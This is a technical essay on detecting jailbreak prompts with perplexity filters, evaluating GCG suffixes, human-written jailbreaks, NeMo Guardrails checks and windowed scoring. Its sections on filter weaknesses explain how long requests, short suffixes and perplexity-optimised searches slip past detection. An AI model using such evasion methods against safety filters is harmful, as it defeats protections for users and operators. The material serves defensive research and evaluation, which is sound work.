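Documents repeat names, phrases and sometimes whole sentences, so a model predicts them better if it raises the probability of text that has already occurred. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how some attention heads, the parts of a model that let each position draw on earlier ones, do this. These induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token, attend to the token that came next, and raise that token's probability. If "Tulsa" followed "in" once, it becomes more likely after the next "in".

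Induction heads are defined by their behavior on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice in a row. During the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises its probability of coming next. Patterns learned from the training data could not predict a random sequence, so the prediction has to come from the text itself. This is why repeated nonsense can score as well as repeated English.

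To test whether such heads matter in large, widely used models, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) disabled the top 1 percent and top 3 percent of heads, ranked by how strongly they matched earlier tokens. The models became much worse at picking up patterns from examples in a prompt, far worse than when the same number of random heads were disabled. However, a 2023 experiment cited in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying. When heads were removed one at a time, starting with the weakest copiers, total copying capacity fell almost in a straight line from the start.

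Each repetition makes the next one more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this self-reinforcement and found it stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repeats significantly raised a sentence's probability in every model it tested. Even sentences of random tokens, which started with a probability near zero, approached a probability of one. The 2022 paper had found a weaker effect for random tokens, so the later result is more worrying for a filter that relies on gibberish being improbable.

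The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time, inserting the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output. More insertions led the model to use the word more often over the next 20 seconds.

A very small amount of repetitive training data is enough to make a model loop. In a small-scale experiment, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) made one training example in a thousand repeat itself endlessly. This hardly changed the model's predictions at first, but once the model had repeated itself a few times, the probability of another repetition climbed towards 1.

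Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is an endless loop, and that in every other document a phrase that has just occurred recurs immediately with probability 0.5. (A real document would repeat itself far less readily, which makes the switch faster.) After n repetitions, the probability that the document is a loop is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.5ⁿ)

This is 3 percent after five repetitions, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen. The probability of another repetition is 0.50 at the start and rises to 0.52, 0.75 and 0.99 at the same points. A model that has learned these frequencies correctly will give the sixteenth repetition a probability of about 0.99. That prediction is reasonable given the earlier repetitions, but it is a mistake to read the resulting low perplexity as a sign that the text as a whole is normal.

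### The arithmetic of a repeated phrase

A ten-token phrase with a surprisal of 4 nats per token has a perplexity of e⁴, or about 55. If the phrase is repeated, each copied token might have a surprisal of 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90.

| Times the phrase occurs | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Mean surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 4.00 | 54.6 |
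| 2 | 20 | 41 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 43 | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 49 | 0.49 | 1.6 |

At 0.1 nats each, ninety copied tokens add only 9 nats to the total loss, while the number of tokens in the average rises from 10 to 100. With more copies, the perplexity approaches e^0.1, or about 1.1. Using the same loss for every copied token is a simplification, since a real model assigns a higher loss to the first copy and a lower loss to later ones, but the fall in the average doesn't depend on the exact figure. Prompts that end in a row of exclamation marks can have low perplexity for the same reason.

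Each copy still adds a little to the total surprisal, so the hundred-token loop is less probable than the single phrase. But the model assigns the loop a far higher probability than an ordinary hundred-token paragraph with a perplexity of 20, which has a total surprisal of about 300 nats.

### High probability and normality

Like the run of nothing but "red" in the toy language, the most likely text need not be a normal one, and a biased coin shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The single most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, and each toss in it has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. The coin's entropy is

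0.9 · 0.105 + 0.1 · 2.303 = 0.325 nats

so a typical run costs about 0.325 nats per toss, three times as much.

Suppose a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time is flipped 100 times. The probability of all heads is about 1 in 38,000. Any particular run with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are some 17 trillion such runs, and together they come up 13 percent of the time. Runs with 5 to 15 tails account for 94 percent of outcomes, and their average surprisal is between 0.22 and 0.43 nats per flip. Seeing 100 heads in a row would therefore be a reason to suspect that something was wrong with the coin, even though it is the most probable single run.

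For a coin, it is standard information theory that nearly all long runs fall in the typical set, where the average surprisal is close to the entropy. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version for language models, whose predictions change at every token. Let pₙ be the model's probability distribution for the nth token of a text x, given the tokens before it. They compare the text's mean surprisal l(x), the logarithm of its perplexity, with the mean entropy of the model's predictions over the same N tokens:

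h(x) = (1/N) · Σ H(pₙ)

If the model generated the text, the probability that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as N grows. This is an asymptotic equipartition property.

The proof goes token by token. When the model draws a token from pₙ, the expected surprisal is exactly the entropy H(pₙ), whatever came before. The difference between surprisal and entropy therefore has a mean of zero at every step, and these differences average out over a long text, as the law of large numbers would suggest. This holds even if the tokens are not independent and the statistics of the text change from one part to the next.

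The result assumes that the model generated the text itself, from the same distributions that produce the score, and that the text is long. It also assumes that every token that can occur has a probability above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰, so that no single unlikely token can dominate the average. These assumptions matter for filtering because a prompt from an unknown user easily meets the last one but usually fails the other two.

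Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on texts by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some about 10,000 tokens long. In the cases they plot, l stayed within two standard deviations of h. They then scored texts that Llama had not written. For a magazine article and a passage by ChatGPT, l was several standard deviations above h, and for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama had evidently memorised, it was several below. Llama gave the next word of *Alice* an average probability of about 99 percent, but it would probably still depart from the text after about a hundred tokens if left to generate it.

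### Two-sided thresholds

The obvious fix is to flag text that scores too low as well as text that scores too high. This works for a message that consists only of a repeated phrase. For example, a lower threshold of 5 would catch the phrase that occurs four times in the table above, which scores 2.9, and the one that occurs ten times, which scores 1.6.

A partial loop is harder to detect. If 60 tokens of a 100-token message have a loss of 4 nats each and the other 40 are copies with a loss of 0.1 nats each, the mean is 2.44 nats and the perplexity is about 11.5, which is unremarkable for English prose. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the loop but cause more false alarms.

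A lower threshold on perplexity also fails to separate loops from harmless familiar text. Llama's predictions on the *Alice* excerpt had a mean entropy of 0.11 bits, and the excerpt's mean surprisal was even lower, so its perplexity was below 1.08. The ten-fold loop had a higher perplexity than that. Any lower threshold that caught the loop would therefore also flag a page of the book that a student pasted into a chatbot, and probably a standard licence that a programmer pasted.

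The right upper and lower perplexity thresholds depend on the length of the text. Wang and colleagues found that most WikiText-2 passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages scored lower, and their scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. A minimum perplexity that suits long messages is therefore too lenient for short ones, so an engineer would need different thresholds for different lengths.

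### Comparison with entropy

The equipartition result suggests comparing a text's surprisal with the model's entropy along that text, instead of with a fixed number. This adjusts for subjects that are predictable in general and adds almost no computation.

Comparing average surprisal with entropy works well for the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Over 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the average surprisal is 0.066 nats, so all heads lies 3.3 standard deviations below the entropy. But as a loop repeats, the model assigns each next token a higher probability, and soon it resembles a coin that lands heads 99.9 percent of the time. That coin lands all heads in about nine out of ten runs of 100 tosses. The surprisal of heads is 0.001 nats and the entropy is 0.008, a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations over 100 tosses. It would take about 9,000 tosses for all heads to fall three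 standard deviations below the entropy.

Once a model is in a loop, further repetition is typical output. Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama's very long texts were often repetitive and ungrammatical, yet l and h still agreed, as expected from their proof. A filter that compares l with h could therefore catch a loop early, while the model's predictions are still uncertain, but stop detecting it as the repetition continues.

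The comparison also fails on ordinary human writing. The magazine article scored well above the typical range for Llama, and most user prompts probably would too. An engineer could measure the usual gap between surprisal and entropy on harmless prompts and set thresholds around it, but then the theorem would no longer determine the thresholds, and the filter would need calibration like any other.

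### Compression ratios

Carlini and colleagues used zlib, a file-compression program, to screen out repetitive text that GPT-2 scored as highly likely. When a string occurs a second time, zlib stores a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, so looped text compresses to a very small size. They divided the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity by the compressed size of the text and looked for the lowest ratios, which belong to texts that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot compress much.

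In an invented example, a news paragraph, a memorised speech and a looped phrase are each 1,200 characters long. Their mean surprisals are 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 nats, and zlib compresses them to 650, 650 and 50 bytes. The loop has the lowest surprisal. Dividing each surprisal by the compressed size in thousands of bytes gives 4.6, 0.31 and 2.0, so the speech now has the lowest score.

To test this, Carlini and colleagues inspected 100 samples from the top 1,000 under each ranking and counted how many contained memorised text. They generated the samples in three ways: without a prompt, without a prompt but with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and with a few words of web text as the prompt.

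| Ranking | From nothing | Extra randomness at the start | From web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Comparing the model with a smaller GPT-2 also beat plain perplexity, with 41, 42 and 58. This comparison is a likelihood ratio of the kind used for unfamiliar documents. The smaller model also copies from context, so the effect of repetition largely cancels out in the ratio.

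The memorised text that the compression ratio found was often common material, such as headlines, licence files and repeated strings from forums, because zlib has no record of what is common on the web. The smaller GPT-2 was better at finding rare material, and found 13 random-looking strings, such as unique identifiers, where zlib found one. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) later combined perplexity with compressed size to pick the true continuation of a training passage from several candidates, and reported only a marginal improvement.

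Carlini and colleagues wanted to discard loops, whereas a filter for strange input is meant to catch them. For a filter, the compressed size alone is more useful than the ratio. A 1,200-character message that compresses to 50 bytes is repetitive whatever score GPT-2 gives it, and the check takes almost no compute.

A zlib compression check catches only literal repetition, so it would miss a message that makes the same point thirty times in different words. Zlib also has no way to encode counting, so it shrinks a list of consecutive numbers much less than a repeated phrase of the same length, although a language model predicts both easily. Short strings compress poorly because the pointers and the file format take up space. Much harmless text is repetitive, including song lyrics, tables, computer logs and program code, so a service whose users paste in spreadsheets should expect false alarms.

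## A GPT-2 filter for machine-made suffixes

GCG's gibberish suffixes have far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Alon and Kamfonas showed this in August 2023, about a month after Zou and colleagues published GCG, in the paper that began research on perplexity filters for jailbreaks. They used GPT-2 to score machine-made attacks, human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity separated the machine-made attacks from most of the harmless text, but it did not separate the human-written jailbreaks from harmless text at all. A filter that flags only high perplexity also misses repeated phrases.

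### The prompts

For the machine-made set, Alon and Kamfonas picked 67 harmful requests at random from AdvBench and ran the published GCG code on them at its default settings. The code searched for suffixes that worked on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and took 50 hours on one GPU. It produced 1,407 prompts, or 21 per request. The figure of 21 is consistent with the 20 suffixes the code generated for each request plus its starting placeholder, a row of 20 exclamation marks.

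The human-written set was a public collection of 79 prompts that supposedly got past GPT-4's safety training. The harmless prompts came from seven sources:

| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | Instructions, with any input text attached |
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | Science and reasoning questions |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | A passage and a question, in a fixed template |
| Python code search | 10,000 | Instructions about Python code |
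| Puffin | 6,994 | Messages that people sent to GPT-4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | A passage and a yes-or-no question, in a fixed template |
| DocRED | 998 | Passages of several sentences |

Two-thirds of the prompts come from Tapir. Puffin, which supplies 4 percent, is the only source made up of messages people wrote to a chatbot. The other sources are mostly datasets for training or testing models.

### How the attacks scored

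Nearly 90 percent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every one with a generated suffix scored above 200. The human-written jailbreaks scored like ordinary text. In *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a participant in an AI safety course rescored the same 79 jailbreaks and got values that typically differed from the originals by 0.2 percent. Most scored between 20 and 60, and a few reached about 150.

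The harmful requests that still ended in the 20 exclamation marks had perplexities below 18, lower than much harmless prose, because a language model soon assigns high probability to another exclamation mark. Alon and Kamfonas regarded these prompts as leftovers from the start of the search. The placeholder had no effect on the target model in their tests, so they did not treat the prompts as real attacks and counted the filter as correct when it passed them.

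That decision conflicts with their rule of labelling prompts by intention, because a harmful request followed by exclamation marks is still a harmful request. But it is hardly different from the same request with nothing after it, which a perplexity filter cannot catch and a safety-trained model should refuse anyway. The choice made little difference to the results. Counting the 10 such prompts in the test set as misses would lower the best F2 score in the study from 94.2 to about 92 percent.

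### Harmless prompts that score high

Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these prompts were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation. Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for prompts with non-English words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols.

Short messages score high partly because the filter ignores the rest of the conversation. "Continue" and "433" are sensible replies to some questions, but GPT-2 scores them without the question. For 33 different one-word messages in Puffin, including "yes", "thanks" and "433", the program could not compute a perplexity and returned "NaN" ("not a number"). The usual code doesn't score the first token, because nothing precedes it. A one-token message therefore leaves nothing to average, and a two-token message gets its whole score from one prediction.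 A filter like this needs a separate rule for one-word messages.

A spelling mistake can greatly raise the perplexity of a short message. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities for three versions of a sentence. "This film is good" scores 136.60 and "This film is bad" scores 237.38, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the first two and flag the third.

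Code, mathematics and foreign languages can have high perplexity at any length. A service for programmers or Portuguese speakers would therefore need its own threshold, or a reference model trained on more of the kind of text its users write.

### Adding length as a second feature

Most of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short. The GCG prompts were never that short, because each contained a complete request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave a classifier each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

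The filter uses LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree divides prompts by simple conditions, such as having more than 25 tokens or a perplexity above 300. Together the trees can apply a different perplexity threshold at each length.

Suppose a three-token reply has a perplexity of 5,000 and a 45-token attack has a perplexity of 450. No perplexity threshold alone can flag the attack and pass the reply, but a rule that flags only prompts with more than 25 tokens and a perplexity above 300 handles both correctly. The length condition lets short messages through and allows a lower perplexity threshold for longer ones, since long harmless prompts rarely have perplexities in the hundreds.

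Alon and Kamfonas trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70 percent of the harmless prompts, and tuned its cut-off on a further share of each. The test set held about 26,000 harmless prompts, 359 prompts with GCG-generated suffixes and 23 human-written jailbreaks. They compared the classifier with two plain thresholds, 400 and 1,000, the second rounded from 997, the best single threshold they found.

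| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only | Harmless prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 1 |

The last column does not appear in the paper but follows approximately from the F2 scores. With TP attacks caught, FN attacks missed and FP harmless prompts flagged, F2 can be written as

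F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

If the threshold of 400 caught all 359 GCG prompts and none of the 23 human-written ones, then its F2 score is 0.833 = 1,795 / (1,795 + 92 + FP), where FP is the number of harmless prompts flagged. This gives an FP of about 268. For the threshold of 1,000, the two F2 scores imply that it caught about 334 of the GCG prompts and flagged about 50 harmless ones. Because the published scores are rounded, the number of harmless prompts flagged could be anywhere from about 20 to 90.

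The estimated false positive rate is about 1 percent for the threshold of 400, 0.2 percent for 1,000, and 0.004 percent for the classifier. At these rates, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag about 10,000, 2,000 and 40 of them respectively. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that plain perplexity filtering risks too many false positives, which seems right for the lower threshold. The higher threshold avoids most of these false positives but misses about 7 percent of the GCG prompts.

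### Why the attacks' perplexity falls with length

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the GCG prompts form a sloping band in which longer prompts have lower perplexity. The 2023 paper uses this pattern without explaining it. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* attributes it to the suffix being about the same length in every prompt while the request varies in length. A longer request adds more ordinary tokens to the average, which lowers the perplexity.

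If the request, with r tokens and perplexity R, doesn't affect how predictable the suffix is, the perplexity of the whole prompt is approximately

PPL = exp( (r·ln R + s·ln S) / (r + s) )

where s is the number of tokens in the suffix and S is its perplexity. The post admits that this independence is a big assumption. Still, with requests averaging 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and suffixes averaging 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000, simulated prompts fell almost exactly on the band of real ones.

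The same averages show what would happen with longer requests:

| Tokens in the request | Tokens in the whole prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 3,190 |
| 15 | 43 | 1,630 |
| 30 | 58 | 437 |
| 60 | 88 | 121 |
| 100 | 128 | 55 |
| 500 | 528 | 15 |

Under this model, the threshold of 1,000 stops working once the request exceeds about 20 tokens, and the threshold of 400 stops working at just over 30. Both thresholds did so well in the test because AdvBench requests are short.

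The reproduction included real GCG prompts from other public collections, some almost 2,000 tokens long. Perplexity fell less steeply with length for prompts with longer requests. But as the length approached 1,000 tokens, it became increasingly hard to tell prompts with a generated suffix from those with the exclamation marks.

The classifier has the same limitation. It learned to recognise GCG prompts from examples of about the same length, because Alon and Kamfonas made every one from a short AdvBench request. They also seem to have split the attacks by prompt rather than by request, so the test set probably contained requests that the classifier had already seen with other suffixes. The classifier had only two features, so it could not memorise wording, but it could learn typical lengths. The F2 of 99.1 percent is good evidence that the classifier recognises GCG suffixes on short requests,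 but not much evidence that it recognises them on long ones.

### What the classifier missed

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because their perplexities and lengths were like those of ordinary prompts. A 2026 audit of human-written jailbreaks found the same weakness.

Alon and Kamfonas write that every miss was human-written, but their table also lists four misses among the 359 GCG prompts, for a recall of 98.9 percent.

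The 23 misses barely affect the F2 score of 94.2 percent because the test set had about 16 GCG prompts for every human-written one. With equal numbers of each, the same classifier would catch about half of the attacks, and F2 would fall to about 55 percent. Nobody knows what ratio a public service would receive, but human-written jailbreaks may make up a larger share than in the test set, since anyone can copy one from a forum, while an automated search needs a GPU and some skill.

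Alon and Kamfonas knew that machine-made attacks could also be fluent. They mention earlier work that kept perplexity low while generating adversarial examples for grammar-analysis programs, and write that their proposal would not apply to attacks with the perplexity of human text. They were more hopeful about other strange-looking input, such as requests written in a cipher or in Base64 (which encodes data as letters and digits), but did not test their filter on it.

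### One attack, one model and borrowed prompts

Every machine-made attack in the study came from GCG, run at its default settings against one model. Alon and Kamfonas note that a longer search might change the perplexities. They had no reason to test many other methods in August 2023, since GCG was new and its code was public, but the thresholds they report are specific to the attacks that code produced.

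Later work on Google's Gemini models supports the general pattern with different attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against Beam Search, which produces text people cannot interpret, but badly against Actor Critic, which produces readable text.

GPT-2 was the only reference model. It is small enough to run with little compute, and the close agreement in the reproduction shows that its scores are easy to replicate. But the thresholds apply only to GPT-2, and the reproduction had to drop tokens from the start of any prompt longer than GPT-2's 1,024-token limit.

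The harmless prompts are probably the weakest part of the design, and Alon and Kamfonas say they would have preferred data that reflected the full range of real use. Puffin's single-word replies, which caused the most trouble, are a small part of a mixture that is mostly complete instructions and long passages. A plain threshold would raise many more false alarms on a chatbot whose users often type "ok" or "next" than the estimates above suggest. The classifier should handle such messages better because it takes length into account.

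*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, by Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025), shows how much the results depend on the prompts. It compared 15 defences on a wide range of harmless and malicious prompts. Its perplexity filter also used GPT-2, but took its threshold from the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, as Jain and colleagues had done. The first set of prompts included GCG attacks, role-play jailbreaks and plain harmful questions, while the second had no GCG attacks.

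| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 9,543 | 10,327 |
| Malicious prompts | 1,844 | 376 |
| Malicious prompts flagged by perplexity | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by perplexity (estimate) | 10% | 15% |
| Malicious prompts flagged by a GPT-2 classifier | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by a GPT-2 classifier (estimate) | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These estimates were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. On the first set, the perplexity filter flagged malicious and harmless prompts at about the same rate, so a flag was almost no help in telling them apart. On the second set, it caught one of 376 attacks and flagged about 1,500 harmless prompts.

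Many of the malicious prompts were harmful questions in plain English, which no perplexity filter could be expected to catch, so the choice of test partly explains the low recall. The false positive rate is harder to justify, since it is at least ten times the rate estimated for Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 400. Zizzo and colleagues may have used a lower threshold, or their harmless prompts may have been shorter or stranger, but the published results do not show which.

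The GPT-2 classifier started from the same kind of model, but Zizzo and colleagues trained it further on labelled malicious and harmless prompts. Training data from the same sources helped its results on the first set. On the second set, which came from sources it had not seen, it still caught three-quarters of the attacks. The contrast suggests that GPT-2 is large enough for the task, and that the average surprisal discards most of the information the model could provide about a prompt.

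### Perplexity heuristics in software

Despite these limits, perplexity filters became standard in the field. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes the filters of Alon and Kamfonas and of Jain and colleagues as established defences, and low perplexity as a constraint that attacks have to meet in practice.

NVIDIA included two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications built on language models. Both use the large version of GPT-2 as the reference model, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*. Developers have to switch both checks on.

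The "prefix and suffix perplexity" check, which is aimed at GCG, computes perplexity separately for the beginning and the end of a message and flags the message if either exceeds 1,845.65. Because the middle of the message isn't scored, a long request cannot dilute the suffix's score. The check covers only messages of more than 20 words, so it avoids the short replies that caused false positives in the 2023 study.

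NVIDIA reports that this check detects 49 of 50 GCG prompts. The maintainers set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so this figure is not a real test. The false positive rate of 0.04 percent is more informative because it comes from harmless prompts that they did not use to choose the threshold.

The "length per perplexity" check divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. A message with length 3,000 and perplexity 30 scores 100 and is flagged, while one with length 60 and perplexity 300 scores 0.2 and passes. The check therefore flags long, predictable text, the opposite of a GCG suffix, and suits the long role-play scripts that many people write as jailbreaks. It would also flag a long message that repeats one phrase.

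| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Upper quartile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The medians are far apart, but the highest score belongs to a harmless prompt. The default threshold is the jailbreaks' mean score, which a few very high values pull well above the median. It catches 31.19 percent of the jailbreaks and flags 7.44 percent of the harmless prompts. Lowering it to the median would catch half of the jailbreaks but flag more of the harmless prompts, up to a quarter of them. Among the false positives, the maintainers found some mislabelled jailbreaks and many prompts resembling the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They consider the check generally safe for simple question answering. Long harmless prompts are more common in other applications,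 where a user may paste in a report or a contract.

Both checks are meant for English only, and according to the documentation, they produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. Running a separate model also takes time. A check took 115 milliseconds on average in a container with a GPU and about two seconds without a GPU. Zizzo and colleagues measured 78 milliseconds per prompt for their perplexity filter and 13 for their GPT-2 classifier.

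NeMo Guardrails now also offers a detector that doesn't use perplexity. It is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that takes an embedding of the prompt as input. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) developed this approach at NVIDIA and describe it in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. On their own test set, their best version caught 78 percent of jailbreaks and flagged 0.9 percent of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a public chatbot, it caught only 19 percent. They did not compare it with the perplexity checks, but its results on their own test set are far better than the 31 percent caught by those checks with 7.4 percent false positives, even allowing for different test data.

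ZeroClaw, a program that passes users' messages to a language model provider, can first check them for GCG-like endings with a simpler filter. According to ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026), the filter uses no language model. It sorts the last 72 characters into classes and computes a perplexity from neighbouring pairs. It also measures the share of punctuation and looks for mixtures of punctuation, letters and digits. It skips messages under 40 characters.

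The default threshold of 16.5 cannot be compared with GPT-2 perplexities because the calculation uses a handful of character classes instead of a vocabulary of tokens. ZeroClaw disables the filter by default, and its documentation advises users to leave it off unless they specifically need it. It also recommends raising the punctuation limit if technical strings trigger false alarms.

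## Scoring a prompt in windows, against an attacker who knows the filter

A long request can hide a GCG suffix from a filter that scores the whole prompt. The usual remedy is windowed perplexity, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately and takes the highest score. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both filters, including against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and tries to keep perplexity low.

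### How an average hides a short stretch

Suppose an ordinary request has 40 tokens with a mean surprisal of 3 nats, or a perplexity of about 20. An attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish with a mean of 9 nats. The total is 120 + 180 = 300 nats over 60 tokens, so the mean is 5 nats and the perplexity is about 148. If the same 20 tokens follow 400 ordinary ones, the total is 1,380 nats over 420 tokens, and the perplexity is only about 27. Many harmless questions score higher than that. A ten-token window inside the gibberish still has a mean of 9 nats and a perplexity of about 8,100, however much ordinary text comes before it.

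Scoring a prompt in windows takes almost no extra computation. In the version that *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes, the model computes every token's surprisal once, and the program averages these values within windows of a preselected size. Because each token keeps its full context, a window doesn't score badly just for starting mid-sentence.

The table below shows how window length affects the perplexity of the window that contains most of the suffix. Ordinary text fills any remaining space in the window. As in the example, each ordinary token has a surprisal of 3 nats and each suffix token has 9.

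| Window length | 20-token suffix | 10-token suffix | 5-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 8,103 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 10 tokens | 8,103 | 8,103 | 403 |
| 20 tokens | 8,103 | 403 | 90 |

A window longer than the suffix also includes ordinary text, which dilutes the score again. The suffix's position also matters if the program cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks, as Jain and colleagues did. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token chunk, but a 10-token suffix may fall half in one chunk and half in the next, and then neither chunk scores above 403.

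The table leaves out harmless text, whose average surprisal varies more in short windows, so it makes very short windows look better than they are. Suppose the surprisals of ordinary tokens have a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3. If they were independent, the average of ten tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.95, so a window at 9 nats would be more than six standard deviations above the mean. The average of two tokens would have a standard deviation of 2.1, so 9 nats would be less than three above, which an unusual surname could reach. A filter with two-token windows therefore needs a much higher threshold to let harmless prompts through, and that also lets some attacks through.

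Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless window has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, a 60-token prompt with six windows has a 0.6 percent chance of a false alarm, and a 2,000-token prompt with 200 windows has an 18 percent chance. A whole-prompt filter instead misses more attacks as prompts get longer. NVIDIA's check avoids most of the added false alarms by scoring only the beginning and end of a message, and other methods drop the fixed window and look for the point where the text becomes unusual.

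### Results on standard GCG prompts

Jain and colleagues used five chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. They generated 20-token GCG suffixes on two of the models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested the suffixes on all five. Each model scored the prompts with its own probabilities.

They set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request, and the windowed filter's at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. In the table, "success" is the attack success rate before filtering, and the last two columns give the share of suffixed prompts that got past each filter.

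| Model | Success with suffix | Success without suffix | Passed plain filter | Passed windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | – | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | – | 1% | 0% |

Both filters stopped almost all the attacks, so scoring in windows could improve detection only slightly here. AdvBench requests are short, and a 20-token suffix makes up more than half of the prompt.

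The second column of the table shows how much that detection helped. Because of how Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds, every harmful request without a suffix passes both filters, so a filter can at most cancel the suffix's effect. For Vicuna, the suffix accounts for nearly all of the harmful answers. Guanaco answers 31 percent of the plain requests, which the filters do not block. Falcon answered more requests without the suffix than with it, so even a filter that caught every suffix would not have protected it. On MPT and ChatGLM, most of the prompts that the filters caught would have failed anyway.

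The success rates are rough because Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I apologize" and "As an AI". A rambling reply with no useful content therefore counts as a success, which may explain part of Falcon's high figure.

Using the maximum as the threshold also makes the filter depend on a single request. If one AdvBench request included a rare name, that name would set the threshold, and adding more requests could raise it but never lower it. A percentile of a large harmless sample would be more stable.

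### When the attack also seeks low perplexity

For the adaptive test, Jain and colleagues had the automated search also optimize for low perplexity under the filter's own reference model. They measured the results on 100 AdvBench requests. The test is demanding because most real attackers don't know which model produces the score.

The attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 percent of attempts passed the windowed one. Its success rate also fell to roughly that of a harmful request with no suffix. When the search put even more weight on low perplexity, the attack stopped working. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful attack.

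The windowed filter held up better because the attack could no longer rely on the request to bring down the average. Take a 15-token request at 3 nats per token and a 20-token suffix at 5.5, well below the 9 nats of the earlier example. The whole prompt has a mean of 4.43 nats and a perplexity of 84, while a window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 245. With a threshold of 100 for the whole prompt and 200 for the windows, the prompt passes the first filter and fails the second. (The windowed threshold has to be the higher of the two, because the highest window in a text is at least as high as the average.)

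Jain and colleagues then varied the length of the suffix, keeping the goal of low perplexity:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The filter caught the shorter suffixes less often. Of the window lengths tested, from 2 to 20 tokens, ten was best on average across the three suffix lengths. This fits the arithmetic above, where a short window is noisy and a long one dilutes the suffix with ordinary text.

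These figures are less reassuring than the summary that the attack did no better than no attack. A success rate of 52 percent is well above the rate for plain requests on both Vicuna and Guanaco, though the average may include a model like Falcon that answers most plain requests. Jain and colleagues report the rates of passing the filter and getting an answer separately. If the two were independent, about 17 percent of the ten-token attacks would have done both, compared with 5 percent of the 20-token ones. Those rates are much lower than the original attack's without a filter, but an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to work.

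### The argument from the cost of search

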